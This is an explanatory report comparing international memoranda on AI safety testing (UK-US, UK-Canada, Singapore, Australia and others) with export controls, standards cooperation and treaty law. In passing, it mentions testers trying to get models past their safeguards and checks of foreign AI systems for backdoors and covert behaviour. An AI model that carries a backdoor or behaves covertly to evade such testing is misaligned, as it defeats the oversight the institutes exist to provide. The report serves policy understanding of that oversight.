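# International Agreements on AI Safety Testing Compared with Export-Control and Standards Cooperation

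## Background: who tests AI models and how governments cooperate on technology

International agreements on AI safety testing are short written arrangements under which government institutes in different countries share methods for testing advanced AI models and sometimes test a model together. Britain and the United States concluded one in April 2024, and other governments have signed similar texts since. Governments have cooperated on technology in other ways for much longer. They coordinate the licensing of sensitive exports, write technical standards, accept one another's test certificates, and sign broad agreements that combine research with trade and investment. The testing agreements are newer and more limited, and it is unclear how far anyone can rely on them.

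### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and hold a conversation, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights (the numerical values learned in training) and run it on their own machines. A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests. An outside tester with enough hardware can therefore examine an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but depends on the developer for access to a closed one.

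An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. To measure a capability, testers give the model a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how many it completes, usually comparing the result with the scores of earlier models or human experts. To test safeguards, they try to get the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A low score on a capability test may mean that the model cannot do the tasks or that the testers did not find the right instructions or tools, so the test shows only the minimum a model can do. In pre-release testing, an outside body evaluates the model before the developer releases it, while there is still time to fix any problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with identifying dozens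 of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing.

### The British and American institutes

Governments were late to start testing AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out that a US federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. No government body did anything comparable for AI models, and the companies that built them did most of the testing. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and developers agreed on testing as a way to manage the risks. The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes that same month, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have since set up similar bodies, often with British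 help.

The British body began as the AI Safety Institute, whose stated goal, according to eWeek, was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, and the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. eWeek called this a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle said the work would not change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start. These accounts are compatible, because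 Kyle cut a part of the published brief that, by Hogarth's account, had never been central to the scientists' work.

Ten days later, a minister promised Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and share the research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). No statute backs that promise. UK AISI is a directorate of a government department and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill.

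The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to examine foreign systems, including those of adversaries, for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

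So far this resembles the British brief, but Lutnick also told CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help secure US dominance of international AI standards. He expected it to work regularly with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences. A foreign institute that cooperates with CAISI therefore has a scientific partner that is also instructed to resist foreign rules and is in the same department as the export-licensing officials.

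The administration hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired them within days, ABC News reports, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. That month the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

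By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called CAISI through most of the events of 2025 and 2026. The likely reason for the change is an order that President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that Lutnick had asked two White House officials about six months earlier to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them. Some critics told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the White House might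 alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more standing and perhaps more money.

### Who owns the strongest models

Most of the strongest models belong to a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.) Whatever institutes agree among themselves, a foreign institute can test one of these models before release only if the company agrees to provide it and the US government, in effect, allows it.

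The second condition had little visible effect in the first years, because the companies were willing and the US government did not object. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official gave the reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration reportedly withdrew the request in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Britain had no legal means to prevent the request or secure its withdrawal.

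An institute that cannot get early access to a closed model can wait and use it as a customer, though the developer may restrict access. Anthropic, for example, at first offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of US organisations. The institute can also test open-weight models, which requires no one's permission. The AI Security Institute tested the cyber capabilities of open-weight models and found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap in cyber capabilities had been six to ten months. Even the shorter gap is a long delay for an institute whose purpose is to give warning before a model is in use.

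The United States and Britain partly depend on each other for AI testing. Stan reports that Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Britain has a well-staffed testing institute but few frontier models of its own, while the United States has the models but little money for its testing centre. American companies and officials therefore have a practical reason to keep the British involved, though no obligation to do so.

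### Forms of cooperation

A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement in which governments or agencies record what they intend to do, usually without taking on a legal duty to do it. It is the most common kind of non-binding instrument. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law, whatever its title, so a document headed "memorandum" can be a treaty if the parties meant it as one. The AI institutes have chosen memoranda. The British summary of the 2024 memorandum with the United States uses the word "intend" for nearly every item on its list.

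Under national export-control laws, a government lists goods, software and technology that nobody may send to certain foreign countries or persons without a licence, and it punishes those who do. The US Department of Commerce used this power when it authorised two Gulf companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. It can also use an "is-informed" letter to require one company to get a licence for something not otherwise controlled. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Governments coordinate their controls by agreeing on what to list, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do for arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses. Each government then writes the common list into its own law and decides its own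 licence applications.

A standard is a document that sets out requirements or methods, agreed by consensus in a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). National delegations of experts, many of them from companies, negotiate the text. Following a standard is voluntary, but a supplier may have no real choice once a law or contract refers to it.

Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows buyers whether a product meets a standard. Exporters often have to pay for it again in each country where they sell. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another, so exporters don't have to repeat the process. The two countries need not have the same rules. For example, a laboratory in the exporting country can test a radio against the importing country's requirements, provided the importing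 government trusts the laboratory.

Broad technology deals are the loosest category. Governments announce them at summits and state visits, and a single text may cover AI, quantum computing, nuclear power and private investment. The Technology Prosperity Deal that Britain and the United States signed in September 2025 is one example. Such a deal may include cooperation between AI institutes as one item among many, which can give that cooperation political backing but also expose it to unrelated trade disputes.

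### A yardstick for comparing them

Political scientists and lawyers have a common measure for comparing instruments this different. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international arrangements along three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

Obligation is the extent to which a commitment is legally binding. Unconditional duties in a text that the parties meant to be binding rank highest, and texts that expressly deny any such intent rank lowest. Commitments with escape clauses and promises only to "endeavor" fall in between. A state can complain and apply political pressure when another departs from a non-binding text, but it can bring a legal claim, demand reparation and in some cases take proportionate countermeasures only when the other breaks a binding agreement.

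Precision is how exactly a text specifies the conduct it calls for. Abbott and colleagues contrast a rule against driving faster than 50 miles per hour with a rule against driving recklessly. Domestic courts can settle what "recklessly" means case by case. Between states there is often no court to do this, in which case the governments that made a vague promise also decide whether they have kept it. The least precise texts are so vague that nobody can establish whether conduct complies with them.

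Delegation is the authority that the parties give a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. It ranges from ordinary bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts whose decisions are binding. *The Concept of International Delegation*, which refines this scheme, points out that precision can limit delegation, because an exact text leaves an outside body less to decide. In the 1998 negotiations over an international criminal court, for example, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime because it wanted to avoid giving the court broad authority.

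Some of the ratings that Abbott and colleagues give show how the dimensions combine.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN programme on sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
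| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The row for technical standards shows why the table should not be read as a ranking of usefulness. Standards are weak as law, yet firms and governments follow many of them closely because each gains from doing what it expects the others to do. Abbott and colleagues do not claim that more law is better. Their definition excludes whether states implement a rule domestically and whether they comply with it, so that researchers can study those effects separately.

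A government deciding which international arrangements to rely on needs to know which domestic law gives each one force. An export-control list can be non-binding between governments, yet an exporter who violates the controls can go to prison because each member enforces the list through its own statute. No statute requires developers to let UK AISI test their models, even if two governments agree that it should be able to.

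The other is what a government loses by leaving. This is distinct from obligation, since binding agreements often contain a lawful way out. Most arms control treaties, for example, let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Among the reasons to stay, Abbott and colleagues mention reciprocity, reputation and damage to institutions that the state values. The loss may also fall on people with influence at home. If a government abandons mutual recognition, its own exporters have to pay for a second round of tests, and they will complain. If it stops sharing AI evaluations, it gives up a partner's data and expertise, a loss that its specialists will feel but few voters will notice.

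## What the AI safety memoranda say

### The UK-US memorandum

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed the UK-US memorandum on 1 April 2024. The next day the UK government published a short note that "summarises key elements" of it. The full text does not appear to be public. The UK government's page for the memorandum has only the note and lists no later update. Two months earlier, the government had published *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), a memorandum on computing power, with numbered clauses. Without the full UK-US text, outsiders cannot tell whether it has an end date, an exit clause or rules on confidentiality.

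The general aim is an "interoperable programme of work", meaning that each institute should be able to use what the other produces. The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. If both give a model the same tasks, software tools and number of attempts, they can compare scores and build on each other's work instead of repeating it. The summary includes no date for this and no description of the shared approach.

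They also intend to "perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is the only item with a number, so it is the only one an outsider could easily check. It is also modest, since either institute could test such a model alone. In her statement to Parliament two weeks later, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), Donelan looked forward to evaluating "the next generation of advanced AI models", but neither the statement nor the summary contains a plan for joint pre-release testing.

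The item on technical research is meant to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models and to "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment". "Sociotechnical" covers both a system and the people and institutions that use it, so the phrase presumably means that the two governments would base similar policies on the research. It is hard to think of an action by either government that would clearly conflict with this.

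The institutes intend only to "explore" staff exchanges, so they could decide against them and still have done everything they said they would. Official publicity omitted this qualification. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* listed "expert personnel exchanges" among the ways the institutes would build shared capabilities, and the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* described an agreement to "enable expert talent transfers". The two governments again addressed talent exchanges in their Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025.

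The broadest item is information sharing "across the breadth of their activities", but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". National laws include those on official secrets, personal data and exports, so a government can narrow what its institute may share by changing its own law, without breaching the memorandum.

The word "contracts" probably rules out more sharing. An institute usually sees a closed model before release under an agreement with the developer, who has good reason to insist on confidentiality. If the agreement bars the institute from passing on what it learns, the memorandum does not override it. The institutes can still exchange their own test tasks, software and methods, along with results for public models. But they need the developer's permission to exchange confidential findings about an unreleased model, which are the findings a partner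 would most want. This limit has a good reason, since developers might well refuse to admit a tester whose foreign partners automatically received everything it found.

The two governments "remain committed" to making similar arrangements with other countries, and intend to work with other governments on standards for testing, developing and using frontier models. The wording was again firmer in Parliament, where Donelan said the institutes "will work together to develop international standards".

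### Britain and Canada, 2024 and 2026

Seven weeks later Britain announced a partnership with Canada. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), a joint announcement confirmed by the responsible ministers, records the two governments' promise to work toward a memorandum. Canada had not yet announced the details of its own institute, but some of the wording is stronger than in the UK-US summary. The two countries "will put measures in place" for staff exchanges and secondments. UK AISI "will share" its priority access to the UK AI Research Resource, a public computing facility, with the Canadian institute for joint research, which is the most tangible offer in any of the intergovernmental arrangements described here.

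Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, when Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, visited London. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published the text as *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), and the Cabinet Office published the same text as *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The text refers to an agreement "first signed in 2024" but does not mention the memorandum the governments had been working toward.

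| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Regular exchange of information on safety standards | Joint work on interoperable security standards; identifying priorities for common international ones |
| Sensitive information | Not mentioned | Sharing through "appropriate Five Eyes channels" |
| Evaluations | Sharing expertise to support existing testing | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; "exploring" coordinated evaluations |
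| Staff | Measures to facilitate exchanges and secondments | "Exploring" staff exchanges |
| Computing power | Sharing, including UK AISI's priority access | Not mentioned |
| American institute | Joint research programme on "Systemic AI Safety" | Not mentioned |

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share intelligence and already have secure ways to pass secret information to one another. Britain and Canada could use these to share, for example, a finding that a model can break into a particular kind of network, which the institutes could not safely put in an ordinary research exchange. This is probably the most useful addition, because findings about dangerous capabilities are often too sensitive to publish.

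The new work on standards is meant to "enable recognition and broad uptake" of good security practices. That goes beyond the exchange of information promised in 2024, but it does not commit either country to accept the other's test results. Coordinated evaluations are also new, but the governments are only exploring them, and the term could mean anything from testing a model together to agreeing who tests which one. The governments would now explore staff exchanges rather than arrange them, and they no longer offer computing power. The renewed partnership covers more security work than the old one but contains fewer definite offers of help.

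### Other bilateral arrangements

Singapore, whose AI safety institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, signed three arrangements in November and December 2024. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) describes a memorandum of cooperation on research, standards, information sharing and the joint development of testing frameworks.

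Two weeks later Singapore announced an "administrative arrangement" with the European Commission, signed by senior officials. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), the cooperation includes joint testing of general-purpose models for capabilities, limitations and risks. Singapore's institute and media regulator will work with the Commission's digital department and AI Office. Unlike the UK-US summary, the announcement does not limit the joint testing to publicly accessible models.

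Singapore's agreement with Australia, DFAT's *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, replaced one from 2020 and is much broader. It mostly covers business links, skills and research, with AI safety as one area among several. It has the full set of clauses that the UK-US summary lacks, including a rule that neither government may disclose information marked confidential without the other's written consent.

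Of the published texts, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) best shows how two AI safety institutes arrange their cooperation. The two departments are to name contact points within 30 days and write a joint workplan within 180 days. These deadlines apply to administration, not to any test. Cooperation "may include" areas ranging from joint research on testing tools to studies of AI-generated content such as deepfakes. The memorandum does not authorise the sharing of classified information, which the Five Eyes channels in the UK-Canada renewal could carry. A department that wants to disclose the other's confidential material "will seek to provide reasonable notice", a weaker protection than the written consent in Australia's agreement with Singapore.

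It is unclear who signed the memorandum. Ayres and Charlton report in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed it at the AI summit in India, but the published text ends with the names of two officials.

Canada seems to have used similar wording with South Korea. Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) announced an agreement that the Canadian and South Korean institutes signed themselves. The agreement covers interoperable standards, measurement science, AI-generated content, and "AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations", a phrase that also appears in the Australian text. Myuhng-Joo Kim, the head of the Korean institute, described it as a "sherpa" and not a regulator.

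Canada's cooperation with the European Union on testing is less developed. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) announced that Solomon and Henna Virkkunen, a European Commission executive vice-president, had signed a memorandum on AI in December 2025. The two sides use the memorandum to exchange information on "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) also promises closer contact between the Canadian institute and the EU AI Office, but mentions more detailed cooperation only as a future possibility.

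Britain added two partners in 2026, including Australia, which was still setting up its AI institute. *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists joint research, information sharing and support for the ten-member network of government AI institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* puts more emphasis on cyberattacks and adds that the memorandum will make staff exchanges possible.

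In November Britain and Norway signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also covers computing and defence. The ministers "committed to explore collaboration" between UK AISI and AI Norway on testing and security, partly through the two countries' cybersecurity agencies. This is a very weak commitment because it doesn't promise any actual collaboration.

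Japan's institute has a public memorandum of this kind with a company, Anthropic, but does not appear to have one with another government's institute. According to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the institute and Anthropic agreed on 29 October 2025 to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate their models.

| Parties | Date | Signed or issued by | Main activities | Funding, duration and exit |
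|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US | 1 April 2024 | Technology secretary and commerce secretary | Shared evaluation methods, at least one joint test, research, information sharing | Not stated in the summary |
| UK–Canada | 20 May 2024 | Announced by both governments | Testing expertise, secondments, shared computing, research | UK AISI shares computing access; no duration or exit clause |
| UK–Singapore | 6 November 2024 | Ministers | Research, standards, information sharing, testing frameworks | Not stated in the announcement |
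| EU–Singapore | 20 November 2024 (announced) | Senior officials | Joint testing, benchmarks, research, standards | Not stated in the announcement |
| Australia–Singapore | 16 December 2024 | Ministers | AI generally, including safety risks and testing methods | Each normally pays its own costs; open-ended; six months' notice; joint review possible after two years |
| Canada–EU | 8 December 2025 | Minister and Commission executive vice-president | AI standards and regulatory sandboxes | Not stated |
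| Australia–Canada | Published 5 March 2026 | Government departments | Testing tools, research, standards, talent exchanges | Each pays its own costs; open-ended; six months' notice |
| UK–Australia | 25 May 2026 | Ministers | Information sharing, testing practice, joint research | Not stated in the overview |
| Canada–South Korea | 8 July 2026 (announced) | The two institutes | Information sharing, measurement science, standards | Not stated in the announcement |
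| UK–Canada renewal | 13 October 2026 | Announced by both governments | Security standards, sensitive reporting, possible coordinated evaluations | None |
| UK–Norway | 12 November 2026 | Ministers | Testing and security practice, computing, defence | "Available resources" only; no duration or exit clause |

The legal limits on cooperation vary more than the activities do. The UK-US summary makes information sharing subject to laws, regulations and contracts. Australia's memoranda with Singapore and Canada, and Britain's statement with Norway, make cooperation subject to each government's policies as well. This is a large exception because a minister can change a policy quickly and without legislative approval.

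### What the texts leave out

No published text or official summary gives one country's institute a right of access to a model in the other country. UK AISI gets promises of access from the companies that own the models. For example, under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models".

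The one possible exception is the promise to "share model access" in the AI Safety Institute's announcement of the UK-US agreement. The official summary does not include this promise. The phrase may come from the unpublished text, or it may loosely describe the plan for a joint test. Even if it is in the full text, an institute that has access under a contract with a developer could share that access only as far as the contract allowed.

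The memoranda also require no action on a result. If a joint test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, neither government would have to warn the public, ask the developer for changes or delay the release. The published wording does not even require an institute to tell its partner promptly about a serious finding of its own. The closest provision is a clause in the Australia-Canada memorandum under which each department coordinates with the other before publishing general information about their joint activities.

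The institutes also do not promise to accept each other's evaluations in place of their own. Canada and the European Union plan exploratory talks on accepting each other's assessments of AI-enabled and cybersecurity products under the EU's AI Act, but these talks do not concern the institutes' tests of frontier models.

The memoranda also provide no new money. Under the Australia-Canada text, neither side is expected to spend more, so joint work must compete with other work for each institute's existing budget. Australia and Singapore may co-fund research under separate arrangements. The clearest exception is Britain's 2024 offer to give Canada access to computing resources, though UK AISI already had those resources.

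Two of the published memoranda, Australia's with Canada and Australia's with Singapore, have clauses on disputes. Both provide for consultation between the governments and exclude any court or tribunal.

The same two memoranda require six months' notice before a government can leave. Australia and Singapore also agreed to carry out decisions already made under their memorandum unless both approve otherwise. But the notice period matters little because so much of the cooperation is optional. A government can remain in one of these arrangements for years while its institute shares nothing important. It can also ask its companies to keep their models from the other country's testers, as the White House did in September 2026, without contradicting anything in the published UK-US summary.

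## What a memorandum can and cannot bind a government to

A memorandum is legally binding only if the governments that signed it intended it to be. Without that intent, neither government has a legal claim if the other breaks a promise. The UK-US memorandum on AI safety almost certainly gives neither government such a claim, though nobody can confirm this without the full text.

### The test in international law

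The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the main rules for making and ending treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever the states call it. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Britain has joined the Convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty.

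Taken alone, the definition is circular, because international law governs an agreement only if the agreement is a treaty. Lawyers resolve this by asking what the parties intended. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) traces this test to a 1966 study by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, and notes that both the British and American governments use it. Some texts state the intention explicitly, but many don't, and lawyers then have to infer it from the wording and the circumstances. Other lawyers prefer an objective test, in which the subject matter, text and context decide the question regardless of what a signatory intended. The two tests usually give the same answer. When they differ, a state may have a legal duty under a document that its own minister considered political.

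Even close allies can disagree about whether a memorandum is binding. In the 1990s, as Bradley and colleagues recount, the United States regarded certain defence memoranda as binding, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom regarded them as political commitments. Similarly, Iran considered the 2015 nuclear deal binding, but the United States did not.

### How courts have applied the test

The leading case is *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994). Both states claimed the Hawar Islands, and Saudi Arabia was mediating. In December 1990 the three foreign ministers signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha, under which the mediation would continue until May 1991 and the parties could then take the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations, and its foreign minister said he had never meant to sign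 a binding agreement. The Court held that the minutes created rights and obligations because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted. It saw no need to examine what the minister had privately intended, because having signed such a text, he could not later say that he had agreed only to a political understanding.

Informal documents do not always have this effect. In 1976 Greece tried to bring a dispute with Turkey to the ICJ on the basis of a press communiqué that the two countries' prime ministers had issued in Brussels. In its 1978 judgment the Court accepted that a communiqué could be a binding agreement, but found that this one did not commit Turkey to accept the case. In 2012 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "agreed minutes" signed by Bangladesh and Myanmar in 1974 were not binding, partly because the negotiators had made their understanding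 conditional on a later treaty.

In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the ICJ held that a memorandum of understanding was a treaty in force, although it had the same title as the AI texts. A Kenyan and a Somali minister had signed it in 2009, agreeing that neither country would object to the other's submissions to a UN commission on the outer limits of the continental shelf, but Somalia's parliament later rejected it. The memorandum was in writing and dealt with matters of international law, and the Court took its clause bringing it into force on signature as a sign that the parties meant it to be binding. The Somali minister had written authority to sign. Kenya had also registered the memorandum with the United Nations, as states do with treaties, and Somalia took almost five years to protest.

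Kenya argued that the memorandum committed the two countries to settling their maritime boundary by negotiation, so they could not go to court. The judges found no such commitment in the text and rejected the argument. A memorandum can therefore be binding and still not contain the obligation that one side wants to enforce.

The 1992 arbitration between the United States and Britain over charges at Heathrow Airport reached the opposite conclusion on legal status. A 1977 air services treaty between the two countries required airport charges to be just and reasonable. After a dispute over the charges, the two governments signed a memorandum in 1983 on how Britain would apply the rule, and the United States later accused Britain of breaking both documents. The tribunal held that the memorandum did not itself create enforceable legal rights, but that it could help the arbitrators interpret the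 treaty because it showed how the two governments had understood their obligations. The memorandum was therefore of some legal use to the United States, but only because a binding treaty covered the same subject. Britain and the United States have no treaty on testing AI models that their memorandum could help to interpret.

### Applying the test to the UK-US AI memorandum

The wording of the published summary suggests that the governments did not mean to create legal duties. The UK government uses "intend to" for the joint work and calls the two sides "partners", where a treaty would normally have "parties". Most of the items are also vague. Under the State Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), a binding agreement needs precise language, and very general terms with no objective way of judging performance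 usually "reflect an intent not to be bound". However, the rules make intention the key factor and recognise that some very general undertakings, including two articles of the United Nations Charter, are binding.

The memorandum's subject matter does not determine whether it is binding. The Code of Federal Regulations lists continuing scientific or technical cooperation, including the exchange of information and the pooling of data, among the arrangements that may be binding. This fairly describes what the two AI institutes planned to do. If the full text worded its commitments as obligations and had a clause on entry into force, an American government lawyer could reasonably classify it as an international agreement.

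The signatures are weak evidence too. Under the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries without written authority, but other ministers generally need it. Donelan and Raimondo, as technology and commerce secretaries, would have needed it, and neither government has said whether they had it. If they didn't, that would be one more sign that the governments wanted a political text.

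The law firm Faegre Drinker's *UK and US Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024) reported that the partnership would "take effect immediately". Non-binding arrangements also need a starting date, so this phrase should not be equated with the entry-into-force clause in the Somali case. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether the memorandum has such a clause or a statement that it is not binding, or how the governments would settle a dispute about it.

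The two governments have been more explicit in other documents. In May 2025 they issued the general terms of an Economic Prosperity Deal (White House, 2025), in which both recognise that the document "does not constitute a legally binding agreement". The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, which covers the Technology Prosperity Deal of that September, calls the two governments "Participants". When a member of Parliament later asked about its legal status, Narayan (2026), in *Trade Agreements*, answered for the technology department that the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and represents "a political and policy-level understanding". The AI memorandum, a narrower text between the same two governments, is unlikely to have a stronger status.

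Even if the memorandum were found to be binding, the United States would owe Britain only one joint test of a publicly available model and a good-faith effort to meet its other commitments. It would not have to provide access to unreleased models.

### British practice

In its official guidance for departments, the Foreign Office distinguishes treaties from memoranda by intention and advises officials to show that intention in their wording. A treaty has "parties" who "shall" do things and it "enters into force", while a memorandum has "participants" who "will" do things and it "comes into effect". The Foreign Office also warns that the title alone does not make a document non-binding.

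In British drafting, "will" is the ordinary verb for a non-binding commitment. The 2024 announcement by Britain and Canada that UK AISI "will share" its computing access therefore need not be read as firmer than the "intend to" in the UK-US summary. The State Department advises American agencies to avoid "will" in non-binding texts because a foreign government might take it as a sign of legal obligation. American lawyers may therefore worry about wording that British lawyers consider plainly political.

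Whether an agreement is binding also determines whether Parliament must see it. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must lay a treaty before Parliament and wait 21 sitting days before they ratify it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers must explain why they still want to ratify and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can then object again, in principle indefinitely. The House of Lords can require an explanation but cannot block ratification. The Act defines a treaty as an agreement that is binding under international law, so none of this applies to a non-binding memorandum. Ministers do not have to publish one or tell Parliament that it exists.

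Donelan told the UK Parliament about the AI memorandum 15 days after signing it, in a statement published on 16 April 2024. Members could ask questions but had no vote, and the statement did not include the memorandum's text.

A government can agree a memorandum without the parliamentary procedure a treaty requires, but a memorandum does not give it binding guarantees. In April 2022 Britain used one for its plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, and a House of Lords committee complained that ministers had avoided the scrutiny a treaty would have received. In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the plan unlawful because the asylum seekers risked being returned to countries where they would be in danger. The government then replaced the memorandum with a treaty, which had to go through the parliamentary procedure, so that it could point to binding guarantees from Rwanda.

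### American practice

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Presidents have long avoided this by making "executive agreements", which bind the country under international law but rest on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers. The government concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989 (Bradley 2024, *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*). The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to report executive agreements to Congress. For fifty years the executive branch interpreted the Act as excluding non-binding agreements, so agencies could make them without informing Congress or even the State Department.

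Congress partly closed this gap in December 2022, and the change took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now report "qualifying non-binding instruments" to Congress every month and publish them at least every 120 days. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee has asked about it in writing. The law exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Classified texts go to Congress but are not made public.

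Under the implementing rules, the factors for judging an instrument's significance include whether it is important to relations with another country, affects the budget, creates a new commitment for the whole nation, or is of interest to Congress or the public. A purely technical instrument can qualify as significant if it is important enough to a bilateral relationship. An agency outside the State Department applies these factors to its own instruments and must send the ones that qualify to the State Department within 15 days. For the UK-US AI memorandum, that agency was the Commerce Department.

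There is a good case that the memorandum qualified. It was new, two cabinet-level officials signed it, both governments publicised it widely, and it came six months after the new reporting began. If Commerce had classed it as significant, the State Department should have published the text, unless one of the exceptions applied. The department apparently did not publish it, so Commerce may have considered the memorandum too minor to report.

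The State Department has reported at least one non-binding instrument on AI, but it is not about safety testing. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) mentions a Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which several countries joined. The paper names none of the AI institutes' memoranda, but it discusses only some of the reported instruments, so the department could have reported one of those memoranda too.

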